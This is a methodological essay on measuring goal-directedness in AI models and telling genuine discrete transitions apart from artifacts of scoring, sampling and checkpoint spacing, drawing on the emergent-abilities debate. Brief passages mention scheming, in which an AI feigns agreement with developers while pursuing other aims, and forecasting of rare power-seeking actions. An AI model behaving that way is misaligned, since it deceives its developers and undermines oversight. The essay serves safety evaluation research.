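# Designing goal-directedness metrics that can detect genuine discrete transitions

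## What is measured and what counts as a discrete transition

Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system uses its abilities and resources to bring about a given outcome. Psychologists use the idea to separate purposeful action from habit and reflex. AI safety researchers have adopted it because a system that pursues an outcome hard enough may do so by means its developers never intended. Some of these researchers expect the pursuit of goals to build up gradually as developers train AI models for longer and make them larger, while others expect a sudden change. Tests on a half-trained model are a fair guide to the finished one if the change is gradual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, warns that such tests offer limited assurance if the change is sudden.

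A useful metric has to distinguish these two patterns. Its designer must first decide what the metric measures and how quickly a change must happen to count as sudden.

### Goal-directedness and capability

Goal-directedness is a propensity rather than a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). Capability is how well a system can do a task, or part of one, when it makes full use of its abilities.

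Ability and effort both affect performance at work, but they can vary separately. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, had 138 students look up product prices in the online catalogues of two hardware retailers for an hour and a half. The task was easy to learn and dull enough that eight further volunteers walked out. The study compared ordinary stretches of work with "maximum performance" conditions, short periods in which people know they are being evaluated and accept an instruction to do their best. Under those conditions, effort rose, and differences in performance were less closely related to differences in effort and more closely related to differences in knowledge and skill. When a supervisor sees only ordinary work, it is therefore hard to tell whether someone is slow because of low ability or low effort.

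A language model can show the same gap between having an ability and using it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) put eight models in a simulated world of toy blocks. A model could measure a block as often as it liked. Each reading had a random error of around a tenth of the block's height, so several readings gave a better estimate than one. The models took more readings when estimating a height was the whole task than when it was the first step towards building a tower. In the larger task, most of them failed to arrange the blocks optimally. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, but it took one reading of each and built a poor tower. These models are old by now, and newer ones may take more readings.

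A model can also score high on goal-directedness when its performance is imperfect. No model in the study performed perfectly on a task that combined planning with building, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored as highly goal-directed because they did about as well as their separately tested abilities allowed.

The definition depends on an outcome that the tester names. A model whose training also rewarded short answers may measure a block only once to keep its answer short. A low score then shows that it pursues the tower weakly, but not how strongly it pursues brevity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead call a system goal-directed if an observer can model its behaviour well as near-optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give reward in only a few situations. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's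 "intentional stance", on which there is no fact about a system's goals beyond how well such a description works. Everitt and colleagues object that such definitions fail to isolate goal-directedness from capability. This objection is serious for detecting transitions, because a system that suddenly became more skilful would also suddenly look closer to optimal, even if it was not pursuing anything harder than before.

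### Why a sudden change is a live possibility

The disagreement about speed has roots in a disagreement about what goals are. This surfaces in arguments about scheming, in which an AI feigns agreement with its developers while it pursues other aims. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks the argument that training will probably produce schemers because more possible schemers exist than non-schemers, and it distinguishes two views of goals. Goal realism treats goals as fundamental to explaining behaviour, and is usually pictured as a network with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that achieves whatever the slot contains. Goal reductionism, which Belrose and Pope favour, holds that a network learns many rules of thumb, each triggered by its context, and that "goal" is an observer's label for the resulting pattern. Neither view is a theory of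 speed, so the link to speed is an inference. A network with a slot and an engine could change its behaviour on many tasks together once training connects them, whereas goal-directedness that consists only of rules of thumb should rise piece by piece. But training could also assemble a slot slowly, and many rules of thumb could start to work together if they all depend on one missing skill. A measured jump would therefore not decide between realism and reductionism. The case against the counting argument doesn't depend on the answer either, since Belrose has described the attack on goal realism as a fallback for readers who still accept some form of the reasoning behind that argument.

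### Runs, checkpoints and a running example

Every claim about a transition relates a score to a control variable, the quantity that varies along the horizontal axis. This may be the training step, model size, or the share of agentic data (records of systems carrying out tasks over many actions) in the training mix. To study changes over training, researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at particular points.

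Results vary with two sources of randomness. The training seed stands for the random choices, such as initial weights and data order, that make training runs with the same recipe differ. The sampling seed stands for the random choices that make a fixed model answer the same prompt differently. Averaging a thousand answers from one checkpoint will average out the sampling randomness, but it gives no information about what a different training seed would have produced.

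The worked examples use a hypothetical agent that chooses between two actions on each trial. One action serves the goal, and the agent takes it with probability *q*. The examples assume for now that the agent can always tell which action serves the goal and can carry out either, so *q* reflects only how much it uses what it knows. Choosing at random would give a *q* of 0.50. A researcher has nine evenly spaced checkpoints from each of two training runs.

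| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth series, *q* | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Jump series, *q* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

### Three findings under one name

A discrete transition is a change between two distinct states that is complete within a very small part of the control variable's range. The more common term in the literature is "phase transition", which is used broadly. Barez and colleagues apply it to qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal representations, and explicitly do not assume that these happen at the same time or discontinuously. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) extends it to any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric of interest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical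 account of deep learning, also uses a narrower notion from physics, the first-order transition, in which the best solution switches from one state to another at a critical point even though the objective that defines "best" changes smoothly. A reported phase transition in goal-directedness could therefore be any of several things, three of which matter for designing a metric.

Three kinds of change can count as a discrete transition. The first is a jump in expected score within a single training run, where the expected score is the average a checkpoint would reach over an unlimited number of samples. The second is a split of training runs into two clusters, in which some seeds score high, others score low and few fall between at the same checkpoint or model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports this split for several skills. The third is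 a change of internal mechanism, in which the network begins to compute its choices differently.

None of these implies another. If every training seed produces the jump series, each run jumps, but all runs have the same score at any given checkpoint and so form one cluster. If half the seeds follow the smooth series and the other half stay at 0.55, every run scores either 0.55 or 0.95 by checkpoint 9, even though no run ever moved by more than 0.05 from one checkpoint to the next.

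A score and the mechanism behind it can also change at different times. In grokking, a small network learns its training examples early but begins to solve unseen ones only much later, and quite abruptly. Researchers who examined the internals of such networks found that the general solution had grown gradually during the long plateau, and that the score jumped once this solution dominated and the memorised answers dropped away. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats the jump as a delayed readout of a slow internal change. An internal change can also be abrupt and still come before the rise in the score. Barez and colleagues report a study in which attention patterns that follow grammatical structure formed during a sharp drop in a language model's training loss, before its accuracy on a grammar benchmark improved, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed the change when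 it happened. Clusters of runs are not a reliable sign of a change in mechanism either, since runs in two clusters may use the same mechanism to different degrees, and all runs may switch mechanism together.

It is not obvious what the relevant mechanism would be for goals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose output encodes the next sub-goal of a programming task. When they transplanted this encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the same operation there in up to 96% of cases. So the model contains something goal-like that affects what it does. But on their account, it keeps re-reading the task description and working out what remains, rather than storing the goal. They studied a finished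 model, so the result does not show how this mechanism arose. If it did arise suddenly, the change would be in how the model extracts goals from its prompt, which is quite different from acquiring a goal of its own. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also gives a reason for caution, because it argues that the environment partly defines a goal, so an agent's internals need not contain all of it.

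### Naming an interval and a size

Strictly speaking, goal-directedness does not normally change discontinuously during training, because training moves a network's weights in small steps. If θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and *g* for the gradient, simple gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η*g*, and the probability *q* of some action changes by roughly −η(*g* · ∇*q*), where ∇*q* is the sensitivity of *q* to each weight. When η is small, the change in *q* per step is ordinarily small too, so a curve that looks steep across checkpoints would normally look gradual if every step had been saved. A model that always outputs its most probable action looks like an exception, because its choice can flip when a probability passes from 0.499 to 0.501, but the probability itself has hardly changed. When the control variable is model size, there are no such intermediate steps to examine,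 because a network has either two layers or three, and each size is a separate training run.

A claim that data can refute must therefore name an interval of the control variable and a minimum change within it. The closest published example is *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026), which studies language agents that must keep track of a growing number of facts about their surroundings. Song and Cai define a "finite-grid" transition between neighbouring tested values, in which success is above one threshold at the lower load, below another at the next load, and falls by at least a set minimum in between. They explicitly do not claim a phase transition in the physicist's sense, which requires an infinitely large system. Their statistical test requires a fall of more than 30 percentage points, with 100 attempts at each setting of the main grid. On one family of puzzles,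 Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more.

The definition is explicit about size, but its interval can be no narrower than the gap between tested sizes. The main experiment tested sizes 5, 10, 20 and 40, so a fall between 10 and 20 could be a steady decline across the nine sizes in between. Song and Cai therefore ran finer scans to locate the boundary. They also varied the difficulty of the task while keeping the model fixed, so only their definition carries over to training, not their findings.

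For the invented agent, such a claim might be that *q* rises by at least 0.20 between two neighbouring checkpoints. The jump series meets this threshold with a rise of 0.30, but the smooth series rises by only 0.05. If the interval is extended to four checkpoint steps, the smooth series also qualifies, since 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. With no interval specified, the smooth series even looks like the bigger transition, because its total gain is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the jump series. The distance between checkpoints also limits how short a transition can be claimed. If checkpoints 5 and 6 are 1,000 training steps apart, the jump series supports the claim that the transition was complete within 1,000 steps, but not within any shorter interval.

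### Three errors

A false jump is an abrupt change in a metric when the underlying behaviour changes smoothly. Suppose the researcher reports only whether the agent passes a threshold of *q* = 0.78. The smooth series and the jump series both fail at checkpoints 1 to 5 and pass from checkpoint 6, so their records are identical and both look like a switch. Barez and colleagues review the long debate over whether the "emergent abilities" of language models are false jumps, produced for instance by scores that credit only exactly correct answers. They conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics.

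The opposite error is a hidden jump, where behaviour changes abruptly but the metric shows a smooth curve or no change. Smoothing a noisy plot can hide a jump. If each value of the jump series is replaced with the average of five neighbouring checkpoints, the five computable values are 0.60, 0.66, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.84, an even climb hardly steeper than that of the smooth series. Averaging over data has a similar effect. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) presents evidence that a model goes through many breakthroughs during training, most of which are hidden when researchers average all the data into one loss curve. A smooth aggregate curve is therefore weak evidence of gradual change.

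A researcher can also identify the shape of the curve correctly but mistake a jump in capability for a jump in goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues note that earlier work on AI often equated goal-directedness with task performance, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) finds that tests of other propensities often mix propensity with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. Suppose the invented agent no longer always knows which action serves the goal. It recognises the right action on a share *k* of trials, always takes that action when it does, and guesses otherwise. Then *q* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. If *k* rises from 0.20 to 0.80 between checkpoints 5 and 6, *q* rises from 0.60 to 0.90, exactly as in the jump series. Yet this agent made full use of what it knew at every checkpoint, and only its knowledge changed. More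 trials on the same task would not reveal the mistake, so the researcher needs a separate test of whether the agent can recognise the right action.

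## Choosing a score that neither creates nor hides a jump

A score is continuous if a small change in behaviour can only change it by a small amount. A score with a pass mark is not continuous, because two agents that behave almost identically get opposite results if one falls just below the mark and the other just above it. Many common scores contain a pass mark, sometimes without their designers intending it. Continuous scores can also mislead, because they can exaggerate differences in one part of the range and understate them in another.

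### How a steady rise becomes a cliff

The earlier pass mark of *q* = 0.78 is an instance of the threshold model, which *From Approximation to Emergence* sets out in general form. An underlying quantity *z* rises smoothly with scale *s*, for instance *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, but the benchmark reports only whether *z* is above a cut-off τ, so its result switches from 0 to 1 at a single point. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves that this can happen however small the steps in the underlying quantity are. A sequence that climbs from 0 to 1 in steps of a millionth must still cross the cut-off somewhere, and the result flips there. The flip shows when the quantity crossed the cut-off but does not measure how fast it was rising.

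An all-or-nothing task has much the same effect as an explicit cut-off. Suppose the invented agent must take the right action 20 times in a row, and its chance of doing so at each step is *q*, independent of the other steps. Its chance of success is then *q*²⁰.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth series, *q*²⁰ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
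| Jump series, *q*²⁰ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the smooth series, *q* rises by 0.05 at every checkpoint. Success on the 20-step task barely changes for five checkpoints, then rises by 0.24 between the last two. In the other series, *q* jumps from 0.60 to 0.90, but success rises by only 0.12. A researcher who looks for a rise in success of at least 0.20 between neighbouring checkpoints would therefore report a transition in the smooth series and none in the jump series. This happens even though *q*²⁰ is a continuous function of *q*, so a continuous score can still create or hide a jump.

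Longer tasks also delay the apparent transition. Alpay and Alakkad considered a model whose error rate per part of an answer shrinks in proportion to λ^(−α), where λ is scale. When all *k* parts must be correct, their bound on the scale at which the model passes a given success rate grows by a factor of *k*^(1/α), which is 400 for 20 parts and α = 0.5. They also tested a panel of language models on questions with multi-part answers. Exact-match scores stayed near zero until a single system scored clearly higher, while partial-credit scores rose smoothly across the panel.

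### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers first argued about this problem in tests of capability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above chance. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA.

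Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring played a part. On six of the tasks they measured cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. This loss improved even among small models whose task scores were flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the sharp rises in score, because these also appeared on classification tasks, which do not require a long chain of correct steps.

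Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that multiple-choice tests have their own cut-off, because the score on a question switches from 0 to 1 when the correct option becomes the most probable. For longer answers, they used the same reasoning as the 20-step example. If a model gets each token (a word or a piece of one) right with probability *p*, it gets all *L* tokens of an answer right with probability of about *p*^*L*. The expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), which is linear in *p*.

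"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score can create a jump, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. The improvement looked smooth when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On larger test sets, the small models also performed above chance, so their apparent zeros came partly from too few questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores, multiple-choice grade and exact match.

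The team also created apparent emergence on purpose. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks.

Older figures illustrate how much this can explain. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion and 80% for 175 billion. If the answers have three digits and errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of these figures, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Whole-answer accuracy rises about three times as fast per tenfold increase in model size between 13 and 175 billion parameters as it does between 6 and 13 billion, while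 per-digit accuracy rises more slowly. Results from three models can't rule out a jump somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but they don't require one.

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported abilities were mirages, but Berti and colleagues think even this went too far in places. They object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. They also point out that a logarithmic vertical axis can make a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. Both complaints are fair, and the first applies widely because a smooth score is useful only if it tracks the behaviour in question.

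Their argument from partial credit is weaker. They list French-to-English translation among the tasks that jump even under continuous scores, but the score in one such case was BLEU, which compares runs of up to four words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that BLEU is discontinuous. It multiplies its results for runs of different lengths, so a perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no run of four words.

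The two sides also differed on how large a jump must be. BIG-Bench's "emergence score" divides the total range of a curve by its typical step (the square root of the median squared step). According to Berti and colleagues, the 2023 analysis counted only scores above 100, whereas they would also consider scores from 20 to 100. But the smooth series scores 8 when plotted as *q* and 58 when plotted as *q*²⁰, so the looser limit would count a steady rise as a jump. The score also depends on the number of models. Berti and colleagues note that four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score only 8.5, about the same as the smooth series over nine checkpoints.

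### Tipping points under continuous scores

A stronger challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested checkpoints on twelve tasks, and compared performance with pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token of the training text. On eight tasks, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

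Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the tipping point remained. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability that the model gives each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. It did fall before the tipping point, but never below 0.75, which is the score for giving each of four options a probability of 0.25 (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). A model that gives a wrong option a probability of 1 scores 2, so a model can improve its score towards 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without getting better at the task.

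This result shows that not every tipping point comes from a discontinuous score, but it does not establish a jump. In Du and colleagues' formula, performance is zero above a critical loss and improves steadily below it, and they describe the improvement below a loss of 2.2 as gradual. That is a kink, a sudden change of slope, rather than a discrete transition between two states. A kink still matters for safety, because nobody could have predicted the later climb by extending the flat part of the curve. Researchers should decide beforehand whether a kink counts as a positive result.

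A continuous score can also lose much of its correlation with training compute because of how it is calculated. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed the calculation of multiple-choice scores step by step, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. The evaluator then discards all text except the listed options, rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 1, and computes accuracy or a Brier score. On one science benchmark, the raw log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, this was true of only 40%. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, and using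 accuracy weakened it further.

The problem comes from the wrong options, whose probabilities also change as models grow. Suppose the invented agent gives the right action a probability of 0.10 among all possible outputs and the wrong action 0.15, so the right action's share of the two is 0.40. If the wrong action's probability drops to 0.02, that share jumps to 0.83 even though the right action is no more probable than before. The share is a continuous score and the jump is real, but it is caused by the change in the wrong action's probability.

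Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which models trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies memorised almost none of the biographies when their share of the mixture was below a critical value. Validation loss, which is continuous, showed transitions as this share changed and as model size changed. The clusters of training runs that Zhao and colleagues reported also persist under a continuous loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities that occur together in several continuous measures of language, such as word length and vocabulary, which makes them hard to attribute to the shape of any one score.

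Other results support gradual change. Berti and colleagues also cite Sun and Wang, who fitted curves to results from thousands of publicly ranked models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition in any. However, fitting a curve to so many different models could blur jumps that happen at different model sizes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that continuous likelihood-based scores make five well-known benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable leaps in capability are.

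Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that emergence concerns how a system's parts produce new behaviour together, which debates over metrics do not address. This is a reason to study mechanisms as well, but the choice of score still matters. Barez and colleagues regard it as an open question which behavioural transitions reflect genuine changes in a model's mechanisms, and researchers looking for such a change would waste their effort if the transition existed only in the score.

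### What survives a change of score

If a score is a continuous, strictly increasing function of the underlying quantity, it jumps exactly where that quantity jumps. Let *s*(*x*) be the quantity at the value *x* of the control variable, and let *f*(*s*(*x*)) be the score. If *s* jumps from *a* to *b*, the score jumps from *f*(*a*) to *f*(*b*), which differ because *f* is strictly increasing. If *s* does not jump, neither does the score, because *f* is continuous.

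The reported curve can differ in steepness from the underlying one because, by the chain rule, its slope is *f*′(*s*) times the underlying slope. For *f*(*q*) = *q*²⁰, the multiplier is 20*q*¹⁹, which is about 0.0002 at *q* = 0.55 and 7.5 at *q* = 0.95. The same improvement therefore looks more than 30,000 times as steep at the end of the smooth series as at the beginning. Rescaling the horizontal axis also changes the steepness, so a rise that looks abrupt against the number of parameters may look gentle against its logarithm.

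Checkpoints are always some distance apart, so both the smooth series and the jump series show steps. Placing checkpoints closer together can help a researcher tell the two apart. If the smooth series still rises evenly when the spacing is halved, the largest step in its 20-step score shrinks from 0.24 to 0.15, and a second halving reduces it to 0.08. The step in the jump series stays at 0.12 as long as the whole transition fits between two neighbouring checkpoints.

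The argument shows that a real jump leaves some trace in the score, but the trace may be too small to detect. If the task requires 100 correct steps instead of 20, the score in the jump series rises from practically zero to 0.00003, and a researcher who runs 1,000 attempts at each checkpoint will probably never see a success. Repeated sampling can detect such rare successes, but it takes many more attempts. An easy task can also hide the jump. If the agent passes by taking the right action at least once in 20 attempts, its chance of passing exceeds 0.9999999 before the jump and has almost no room to rise.

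### Scoring goal-directedness

The same calculations apply to scores that a researcher might use to measure goal pursuit. The table below gives the largest rise between neighbouring checkpoints under five of these scores. For the last two, a judge rates each answer from 0 to 100, and the score is the share of answers rated above a cut-off. The ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 100*q* and a standard deviation of 5.

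| Score | Smooth series | Jump series |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right actions, *q* | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Success on all 20 steps | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Log-probability of the right action | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Share of ratings above 78 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Share of ratings above 50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Success or failure on a whole task is the easiest score to collect and often the one that matters most in practice. An agent that completes a harmful 20-step plan in 36% of attempts is far more dangerous than one that does so in 1%, even if its behaviour changed smoothly. But success on the whole task doesn't reliably show whether the agent's goal-directedness jumped. Researchers also can't safely infer *q* from the success rate, because real steps are rarely independent. An agent may notice a mistake and recover, or it may abandon the goal at one step and never return to it. If all 20 steps always succeeded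 or failed together, the success rate would equal *q*.

The share of optimal actions avoids this compounding and is the quantity of interest in the running example. It still contains a cut-off if the agent always outputs its most probable action, but the researcher can remove this by sampling from the agent's probabilities. The measure also imposes a cut-off by counting a nearly optimal action as a complete failure. Where actions vary in quality, a graded measure works better, such as the number of readings a model takes of each block before it builds a tower.

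Log-probabilities shift long before the agent's visible behavior does, but they magnify changes in probability near zero. A rise in the right action's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to its natural logarithm, over five times as much as a rise from 0.60 to 0.90, although the agent still almost never takes the action. Many developers of commercial models do not disclose these probabilities. If a model reasons before it acts, the probability of an action also depends on that reasoning, so the researcher has to average over many samples of reasoning.

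A judge's rating is useful for behaviour that has no single right answer. But reporting only the share of ratings above a cut-off, as some studies of emergent misalignment do, brings back the threshold model. The cut-off of 78 makes the smooth series look abrupt, with a rise of 0.38 in one step. If individual ratings varied more, with a standard deviation of 20, the largest step would be only about 0.10, so the apparent sharpness depends partly on how consistent the answers and the judge are. The cut-off of 50 nearly erases the real jump, because almost all of the agent's answers pass both before and after it. Even the full ratings may contain a hidden threshold, since a judge may treat everything below some standard as equally bad. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether human judgement works this way.

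### Which scores to report together

Researchers looking for a transition should report the share of correct actions per step, with the chance level marked, alongside success on the whole task. They should apply the minimum transition size to the per-step share. They should also report the log-probabilities of the correct action and its main alternatives, before any rescaling, if the model's probabilities are available. They should report the distribution of ratings at every checkpoint, as well as the share above any cut-off, if a judge rates the answers.

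The researcher should choose the deciding score before seeing the curves. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes some 88,000 combinations, and a few will show a jump by chance.

If the per-step share and the log-probability of the right action both rise between the same two checkpoints, that is good evidence of an abrupt change in behaviour. If only whole-task success jumps, the researcher should report a sharp change in outcomes without claiming that the underlying behaviour jumped. If the right action's share jumps while its log-probability stays level, the researcher should examine the alternative actions, because the agent may have stopped giving in to a distraction or may only have changed how it words the wrong action. If a score stays near its floor or ceiling throughout, the researcher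 should change the length or difficulty of the task before concluding that there was no jump.

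## Setting the number of samples and the spacing of checkpoints

A measurement's resolution is the smallest difference in behaviour and the narrowest interval of the control variable that it can distinguish. Taking more samples per checkpoint makes the scores less noisy, so smaller differences become visible, while spacing checkpoints more closely shows how quickly a change happened. Adding samples cannot make up for checkpoints that are too far apart, or the reverse.

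### What a given number of samples can show

A model may be capable of a behaviour that never appears in a test. If the behaviour occurs at rate *p*, a test of *n* independent samples misses it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. The limit is 0.095 after 30 samples without an occurrence and 0.001 after 3,000.

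Even at the lower limit, a behaviour can occur often when a model has many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a rate of 0.001, a billion queries would produce the behaviour a million times. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also forecast power-seeking actions this way. The method extends a test of one fixed model to more queries, so it can't predict what a later checkpoint will do.

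To find a transition, a researcher has to compare checkpoints. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. For independent trials of the invented agent, it reduces to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)] / (*q*₂ − *q*₁)²

where *n* is the number of samples per checkpoint. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does. Nine checkpoints allow eight comparisons between neighbours, and with a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three. The last column divides the 5% among the eight comparisons.

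| Change between neighbours | Samples per checkpoint, one comparison | Samples per checkpoint, eight comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.90 (jump series) | 29 | 47 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 (start of smooth series) | 1,530 | 2,500 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 (end of smooth series) | 430 | 700 |

*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for such calculations, reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that, after the correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant.

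About 30 samples per checkpoint are therefore enough to report a large rise between checkpoints 5 and 6, but not a change between two stable states, because they can't show that behaviour was flat before and after the rise. At that sample size, the difference between two checkpoints at 0.60 has a margin of error of ±0.25, which is easily wide enough to hide the steady climb of the smooth series. Pooling checkpoints makes such a climb easier to detect. With about 75 samples per checkpoint, a straight line fitted through checkpoints 1 to 5 would detect a climb of 0.05 per checkpoint with 80% power.

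These figures assume independent trials, but test questions often come in related groups. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that calculation implied. Repeated answers to the same questions help only up to a point. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, no number of answers would get it below 6.6.

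Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable answers, is not a legitimate way to reduce noise. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study. A temperature of zero also brings back the cut-off that arises when an agent always outputs its most probable action.

### Sampling until the behaviour appears

A fixed sample size is awkward when success rates range from one in two to one in a hundred thousand. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that takes more samples for questions with lower success rates. It samples and checks answers to a question until *r* of them have passed. If this takes *K* samples, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. Hu and colleagues set *r* to 1 or 2 and capped *K* at 100,000 for most tasks and 10,000 for programming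 problems, so that sampling would stop even if too few answers passed. They then averaged the estimates over all questions.

In one study, researchers trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one series on code and the other on code mixed with text. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded at rates of around 0.00001, and these rates rose steadily with model size. An apparent jump from zero was therefore an artifact of taking too few samples.

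Hu and colleagues used the six smaller models to predict the success rate of the largest. They assumed that the rate follows exp(−*cN*^(−α)), where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are fitted constants. On programming problems, the prediction for the code series was 0.05987 and the measured rate was 0.05990, an error of 0.05%. This headline result must be partly luck, because even 10,000 samples on each of the 164 problems would leave a standard error of roughly 0.3% of the rate. The other predictions were off by 1.7% on questions about dates, 2.9% on programming for the mixed series, and 19% on guessing films from emoji.

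In another group of eight tasks, which required models to copy unusual patterns from examples, five did not fit the formula. Under the formula, log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log *N* is a straight line, but on these five tasks the line bent downwards, so improvement sped up as models grew. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". They prove that needing several correct steps would bend the line upwards, and suggest instead that a model contains several circuits able to solve the task, with a faster-improving one taking over at larger sizes. They describe their test of this idea as superficial. The curves are smooth, so accelerated emergence is not a discrete transition, but it could make forecasts from small models far too low.

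The bias in PassUntil's estimate, *r*/*K*, distorts the shape of a curve. With *r* = 1 and a true rate of 0.001, the estimate averages 0.0069, because an occasional early success produces a very high value. At a true rate of 0.1 it averages 0.26, so a hundredfold rise would look like a 37-fold one. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, gives the alternative estimate (*r* − 1)/*K*, which removes nearly all of the bias but is always zero when *r* = 1. A larger *r* is better if the budget allows. With *r* = 20, the standard error is about a quarter of the rate, whether the rate is 0.01 or 0.0001.

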